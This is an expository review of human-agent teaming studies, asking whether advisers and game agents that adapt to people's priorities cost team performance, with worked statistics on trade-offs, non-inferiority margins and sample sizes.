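If switching saves 10 seconds each time the job comes up and arguing for it takes 30 seconds, a person with a 50 per cent chance of switching is worth trying to persuade when the job will come up more than six times. For someone who has already refused once, the 13 per cent chance from the experiment would raise that threshold to about 23 times. The inequality leaves out the damage to trust, which matters more the longer the partnership lasts.

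### Whose priorities define the result

In these robot experiments, the designers decided which plan was better, but people often reasonably disagree about this because they want different things. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) examined such a case. In the study, 54 students searched 40 places in a simulated town for gunmen. Before each search, an AI system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds but protected the person from injury. The person made the decision, so the system was advising them rather than acting jointly with them.

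Before each mission, participants set a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time. The researchers used this weight w to calculate the team's performance:

$$\text{performance} = w \times (\%\ \text{health left}) + (1 - w) \times (\%\ \text{time left})$$

A mission that ends with 90 per cent of health and 30 per cent of time left is worth 78 to someone with w = 0.8 and 42 to someone with w = 0.2.

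Each participant worked with three versions of the adviser. One assumed that the person shared its priorities. Another learned the person's priorities from whether they took its advice, and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third also learned the person's priorities, and adopted them as its own. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the adviser started with a good estimate of what students usually want, based on earlier data. In the second, with 24 people, it started with no such estimate.

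| Measure | Assumes shared priorities | Learns but keeps its own | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate: average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good estimate: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No estimate: average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No estimate: advice taken (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No estimate: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the person's priorities increased trust only when the system had started with no estimate of them. People in that experiment also found the adviser that did this less frustrating and thought they had performed better with it. When the system started with a good estimate, it had little left to learn, and people were less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted than on the one that did not (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

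None of the differences in performance was significant. With adaptation, scores fell by 5.6 points in one experiment and rose by 5.7 in the other, so the results don't clearly show whether adapting helps or harms. The highest scores came from the experiment where the system started with a rough estimate of what students wanted. A good default may therefore have helped more than personal adjustment, but the comparison is loose because the groups were different.

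The performance measure also favours adapting, because it scores every mission by the person's own priorities. An adviser that adopts a cautious person's priorities might well make the team slower, which would be a worse result for an employer who cared only about speed, but the study doesn't test this. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a follow-up, examines whether matching people's priorities always helps. In its simulations, a match was important for trust when the task was risky overall.

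### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

An adviser can defer to a person's priorities, but if it also matches their beliefs about facts, it will repeat their mistakes. If it keeps contradicting them, they may stop paying attention to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, using a simple model of how people take advice.

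In their model, a person who is confident enough in an answer keeps it whatever the AI advises. A person who is unsure accepts the AI's answer with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. The AI therefore earns trust on cases where the person doesn't need it, and can use that trust only on the others. Let d be the share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees, and let e_A and e_H be the error rates of the AI and the person on the unsure cases. The team's error rate on the unsure cases is

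$$(1-d)\,e_A + d\,e_H = e_A + d\,(e_H - e_A)$$

Suppose people get 40 per cent of these cases wrong. An AI that gets 20 per cent wrong and disagrees with a tenth of people's confident answers leaves the team with an error rate of 22 per cent. A more accurate AI that gets only 15 per cent wrong but disagrees with four tenths of the confident answers leaves the team with a higher error rate, 25 per cent.

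Even an AI that never errs will sometimes disagree with people. If people are correct in 90 per cent of their confident answers, the AI has to contradict them in the other 10 per cent.

To show that one model cannot do both jobs perfectly, Amin and colleagues write L_a for the loss from disagreeing on confident cases and L_c for the loss from errors on unsure ones. Both depend on the model's parameters θ. They then ask how much L_c rises for each unit by which L_a falls, if one adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves agreement fastest:

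$$T(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla L_c(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla L_a(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_a(\theta) \rVert^2}$$

Each gradient ∇L points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, T is positive, and more agreement means worse corrections. Near the best possible agreement, the gradient of L_a shrinks towards zero while that of L_c does not. As long as the two remain opposed, T then grows without limit, so the last gains in agreement worsen the corrections most per unit gained.

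The proof covers simple models such as logistic regression, which must use the same few parameters for both kinds of case. A more flexible model could in principle learn to agree with people on one kind and correct them on the other, since no case belongs to both. The trade-off therefore comes more from the limits of a particular model than from advice in general.

### Two specialists and a switch

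Amin and colleagues propose two models. The aligned model learns to give the answers people give when they are confident, including their mistakes. The complementary model learns to give correct answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to ask people how sure they are. They prove that this rule comes close to choosing perfectly between the two models under certain conditions, chiefly that the aligned model is the more confident one wherever the person is confident.

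They also derive a minimum for the advantage over a single model, given a perfect switch:

$$\Gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2$$

Here p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the two specialists' parameters, and μ describes how sharply the losses curve. κ is 2α − 1, where α is now the share of confident answers that are correct. Two models help most when the cases divide evenly between confident and unconfident (p = 0.5) and the two groups need very different answers. If people were always confident or never confident, one model would be enough. A simulation of college admissions showed the same pattern.

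The main test used WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The table shows the percentage of the 4,054 test photographs that each system got right, alone and as an adviser. People without advice got 65.1 per cent right.

| System | Alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
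| Aligned model | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Complementary model | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two specialists with the switching rule | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The researchers report relative gains of up to 9 per cent over the standard model and 6 per cent over the single model trained for the team, or 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. The aligned model is a clear case of adaptation to people lowering the team's result. People did worse with its advice than they would have done alone, because its agreement on the easy pictures led them to trust it on the hard ones.

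Even without a person, however, the pair of specialists was far more accurate than the standard model. The researchers had stopped training each model when it was about as accurate as a person, so that the person could still contribute, and two such models can learn more between them than one. Part of the team's gain may therefore come simply from better advice. A fairer comparison would use a single model as accurate on its own as the pair.

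Amin and colleagues tested this advice only on simulated people, whose mistakes and confidence they modelled on 4,644 real answers about 500 of the pictures. The simulated people followed the rule for trust that the theory assumes, so the experiment cannot test whether real people follow it.

Under that rule, a confident person never changes their answer, so agreeing with a confident mistake does not lower the team's result. But real advisers sometimes talk people out of such mistakes, and in the experiments on sycophancy, agreement made people more certain they were right. If advice has either effect, the aligned model would do harm that is not reflected in the reported gains.

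## Do the published studies show that nothing was lost?

Mayer and colleagues write in their abstract that human-centred design can make an agent more likable "without reducing performance". They base this on finding no clear difference between two team scores. That result could mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one.

Suppose one agent's teams have a true win rate of 50 per cent and another's have a true win rate of 45 per cent. If researchers record 150 matches with each agent, an ordinary significance test has only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most such studies would therefore report no significant difference, and readers might conclude that the second agent was just as good.

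### How to test for the absence of a loss

No experiment can prove that two agents are exactly equal, because there could always be a difference too small to measure. Researchers can show, however, that any loss is too small to matter. They first choose a non-inferiority margin M, the largest loss that they agree to count as no loss. They then estimate the difference d, which is the considerate agent's result minus the task-maximising agent's, and its standard error SE, which measures how much d would vary by chance if they repeated the study. They conclude that the considerate agent is no worse only if

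$$d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -M$$

The left-hand side is the lowest difference still reasonably compatible with the data. The number 1.645 is chosen so that an agent whose true loss is exactly M passes the test only 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the win rate falls by 1 percentage point and the standard error is also 1 point. The left-hand side is then about −2.6, so the agent passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the result, because afterwards they could always find one that the agent passes. In a much larger study with a standard error of 0.2 points, the same agent would pass with either margin even though it would almost certainly be slightly worse, because passing only means that the loss, if there is one, is small enough to accept.

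A non-inferiority test also gives researchers a reason to measure performance carefully, because erratic scores increase the standard error and make the test harder to pass. If researchers instead count failing to find a difference as success, a small study with inattentive participants and erratic scores is the most likely to succeed.

The size of the margin should depend on who bears the loss. A casual player may not notice winning one fewer match in every fifty, but a professional team probably would. Nikolaidis and colleagues set a margin in advance for their table-carrying experiment, but they applied it to people's ratings of the robot rather than to how well the pair did the job.

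### The target-catching game

In the study by Mayer and colleagues, the claim that nothing was lost depends on Omit, the agent that leaves alone whatever the person is chasing. They write that teams with Omit "performed as well as, and sometimes better than" teams with Ignorant, the agent that maximises task performance.

With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly more, but the preprint reports only that the Bayes factor for a difference was below 1. The researchers' own convention requires a factor below one third for even moderate evidence of no difference, so a factor reported only as below 1 is not enough. With few targets, Ignorant's teams scored slightly more, and the paper reports no Bayes factor.

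To know how large a loss the data rule out, the designer needs the difference in team scores and its standard error. Even a Bayes factor below one third would show only that the data favour exact equality over a range of possible differences, some in Omit's favour and some against it.

The study's size limits how small a loss it could rule out. Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents, so about 115 people played a three-minute round with each agent at each setting. If Omit and Ignorant were in fact equal and all these rounds were independent, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of about one third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from round to round. For instance, if team scores had a standard deviation of 6 per cent of the available points, the study would probably rule out a loss of 2 per cent of those points, but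 not of 1 per cent. About 29 people played with both Omit and Ignorant, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

Omit's result probably also reflects some luck, because Omit was picked out for its good result from the four considerate agents that Mayer and colleagues tested. The teams of the other three scored clearly less than Ignorant's. A new experiment with only Omit and Ignorant, and a margin fixed in advance, would avoid this selection problem. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can already calculate how large a loss the original experiment excludes.

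The data are too imprecise to support the general statement in the abstract, but they are not evidence that Omit lowers the team's score. The best guess is that Omit doesn't lower the score when there are many targets and lowers it slightly when there are few.

### Honor of Kings

Gao and colleagues report enough about their matches for a rough check. Each group of 15 players played 300 matches, 20 per person, with two kinds of agent. They do not state whether each group's matches were divided equally between the two kinds, but all four win rates correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 150, as an equal split would produce.

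| Group | Wins with Wukong | Wins with gain agent | Change in win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 78 of 150 | 70 of 150 | −5.3 points | −17 to +6 |
| Top 30% | 51 of 150 | 45 of 150 | −4.0 points | −15 to +7 |
| Average of both groups | | | −4.7 points | −12 to +3 |

Each interval contains zero, so the agent trained on human gain may not have hurt the teams' performance. But the top players may also have lost 17 more matches in every hundred, enough for anyone who cares about winning to notice. With these results, the agent would fail a non-inferiority test for the top players at any margin below about 15 points.

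These intervals treat every match as independent, although each person played about ten matches with each agent. Lasting differences in skill largely cancel out because everyone played with both agents, but differences in how people respond to the agent remain. If the agent's true effect on the win rate varied between players with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for the top group would widen to roughly −21 to +10.

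Ruling out a small loss would take a much larger study. For a test with an 80 per cent chance of passing an agent that is truly as good, the number of matches needed with each agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2\,p(1-p)}{M^2}$$

where p is the win rate. With a win rate of 50 per cent and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is about 7,700. Gao and colleagues had 150. At ten matches per person with each agent, they would have needed about 770 players in place of the 15 in each group, and at their rates of pay the bill would have come to roughly $92,000. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,240 matches per agent, and a margin of 10 points about 310. If the agent really lowers the win rate by 1 point, showing that the loss is below 2 points takes four times as many matches, about 31,000 with each agent.

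Match results are especially uninformative because each is only a win or a loss, and in these matches the game also picked the characters at random from more than 100. The ratings were much easier to compare. Among the top players, the new agent led by 1.1 points in overall preference, and the 95 per cent intervals extended less than 0.3 points on either side of each average. Although the same 300 matches were ample to show that people liked the new agent more, they were far too few to show that it won as often. A finer measure, such as the lead in gold after ten minutes, might need fewer matches, though a team can be ahead in gold and still lose.

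Gao and colleagues expected some loss, since in their view improving an agent's ability to help with personal goals "inevitably sacrifices" some of its ability to win. In addition to the matches against people, they ran 10,000 simulated matches per agent with their human model as the player, enough to measure a difference in win rates to within about 1.4 percentage points either way. The win rate fell slightly in the simulated matches too. Together, the two sets of matches make a small loss more likely than none.

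### Ten studies side by side

The table compares ten studies in which people worked with an agent towards a shared result and researchers measured both performance and some form of liking. A significantly better result rules out a loss, but a loss remains possible where the difference is not significant.

| Study and task | People | Comparison | Liking | Performance | Loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
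| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | 114 | Fictitious Co-Play v. self-play | Preferred | More deliveries | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, Overcooked | 119 | TALENTS v. ordinary best response | Higher fluency and trust | Higher score | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, Overcooked | 73 | Varied kitchens and partners v. five other methods | Less frustrating | Higher score | Yes |
| Du and colleagues, spacecraft landing | 20 | Copilot with v. without empowerment reward | More control, not significant | 33% v. 17% landed | Yes |
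| Mayer and colleagues, catching targets | 287 | Omit v. Ignorant | Chosen by 82% (few targets) and 71% (many) | Slightly lower (few), slightly higher (many) | No |
| Gao and colleagues, Honor of Kings | 30 | Gain agent v. Wukong | Up 1.1 and 1.3 points out of 5 | Win rate down 5.3 and 4.0 points | No |
| Siu and colleagues (2021), Hanabi | 29 | SmartBot v. Other-Play | SmartBot preferred | No significant difference | No |
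| Bhat and colleagues, searching a town | 54 | Adopting the person's priorities v. assuming shared ones | Trust unchanged in one experiment, higher in the other | Down 5.6 and up 5.7 points, not significant | No |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, carrying a table | 69 | Guiding v. insistent robot | More trusted | 57% v. 100% used the better plan | No, a loss occurred |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, directing a robot arm | 51 | Guiding v. insistent robot | More trusted | Fewer reached the better bottle | No, a loss occurred |

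The three Overcooked studies compared agents that had all trained to maximise the score, so they do not test whether an agent can give up some of the work without any loss. Du and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their copilot was also rewarded for keeping the pilot's options open, but the evidence that people liked it more is weak.

The measures of liking are not always separate from performance either. Li and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with several statements, including one that they felt satisfied with the overall team performance. A higher team score would raise agreement with that statement even if people felt the same about the agent.

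### What the reviews pool

If studies make the same comparison, a meta-analysis can combine their results to detect or rule out effects that each study is too small to measure. Fifty experiments the size of the one in Honor of Kings would together have nearly enough matches to rule out a 2-point loss.

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), Zhou, Corbett and colleagues combined 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or another person. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. In 23 studies of objective task performance, the average difference was 0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.12. The Bayes factor was 0.062, so the data were about 16 times more probable if partner type made no difference than if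 it did. This is strong evidence of no difference under the convention that Mayer and colleagues use, and the interval excludes an average loss of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

People nevertheless found the artificial partners less likable than human ones, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.54 when the agent and the human partner looked different, and 0.06, which was not significant, when they looked the same. People can therefore like a partner less while performing just as well, and the partner's appearance may be the reason.

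Zhou and colleagues found an average effect on performance near zero, but they compared agents with people, so the result doesn't transfer to the choice between considerate and task-maximising agents. They also included only studies in which the two partners were equally good at the task, which makes equal results more likely. The effect varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the average may combine some losses with some gains.

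Two other meta-analyses address related questions, but neither compares an agent that adapts with one that only maximises the score. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* describes one that combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare the task performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes the other, which examined when people prefer an AI to a human.

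Two reviews of adaptive agents suggest why the studies' results are difficult to pool. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) finds that the field's results are fragmented and that many studies lack a coherent theoretical basis. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists the performance measures used, which range from success in a maze to human–robot fluency. For several studies it lists no measure of team performance, so those studies could not help test whether performance was lost.

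The teams also differ. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* sorted 54 experiments into groups by how team members depend on each other, divide roles, lead and communicate. Five groups contained at least three experiments each, and eight experiments fitted no group. In 18 of the 54, the person's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. Averaging the results of such a study with those of a study about catching targets would produce a number that describes neither. According to the review, findings from one group may not carry over to another.

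In a UC Irvine project that Mark Steyvers helps lead, researchers plan to measure perceived fairness, teamwork and agency together with performance, in tasks that include visual target tracking and simulated navigation, and to publish the data. This may make pooling easier, because studies that share both kinds of measure could be combined even if each is small.

### Minutes with a new partner

In the target-catching game, people rated an agent after three minutes with it. They may have spent much of that time learning the game, which would add noise to the score and could hide a difference between agents.

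A longer study could shift the result in either direction. People who play with Ignorant for an hour might learn which targets it will go for and stop competing for them. Its teams would then score more, and the loss in score from choosing Omit would grow. People who play with Omit might learn to rely on it and plan several catches ahead, which would reduce that loss or turn it into a gain. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to keep out of the way of an inflexible partner in Overcooked, so at least the first kind of learning does happen.

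How much people like an agent may also change over time. An agent that steps aside is a pleasant surprise after one that does not, but the surprise wears off, and people may then start to notice the lost points. The Honor of Kings players spent much longer with each agent, about ten matches of 10 to 20 minutes. Comparing their first few matches with their last few would show whether the preference was fading, though with 15 players in a group, the comparison could detect only a large change.

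Experience may also help less when people think their partner is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert posed as the AI. Teams with this supposed AI did significantly worse than teams that appeared all-human, and the gap widened as the task became harder. The teams that appeared all-human also gained more from repeated sessions. Comparing two AI agents avoids part of this problem because people know that both are machines, but the study's results still suggest that first-session performance is a poor guide to what a team can eventually achieve.

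### Who takes part, and what they have to lose

Participants recruited online for a fixed fee have little reason to mind a lower score. In the first target-catching experiment, people could choose the more agreeable agent without losing anything, and some may not have tried hard with either agent. Both factors make it easier to find that people like the considerate agent and that the scores do not differ.

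The Honor of Kings players were a better test in this respect because they had all played for more than three years and earned extra money for each win. But they are a narrow group, and what they want from a game may be a poor guide to what a nurse or a warehouse worker wants from a robot.

Zhou and colleagues found that people who read a description of a partner and imagined dealing with it rated agents 0.71 standard deviations below humans on qualities such as empathy and concern for the customer's needs. Among people who interacted with a partner, ratings of agents and humans did not differ significantly. Experiments based on imagined situations or videos may therefore misjudge how much people would like the same agent after working with it.

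### A loss compared with what?

A considerate agent can do no worse than a weak one and still lose points by being considerate. Suppose Omit's teams score 1 point less than Ignorant's, and a third agent, which knows the person's target but uses it only to raise the team score, would score 3 points more than Ignorant. Omit might then pass a non-inferiority test against Ignorant with a margin of 2 points, even though its rule lowered the team score by 4.

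Mayer and colleagues chose their baseline because the whole game ran in participants' web browsers, where a trained multi-agent system would have been hard to run in real time. They suggest studying agents trained by reinforcement learning in future work.

The Honor of Kings study lacks a baseline version of Wukong that practised with the human model but was rewarded only for winning. If that practice improves teamwork, this version would win more often than the original Wukong, and the average loss of 4.7 points would understate what players gave up for their personal goals.
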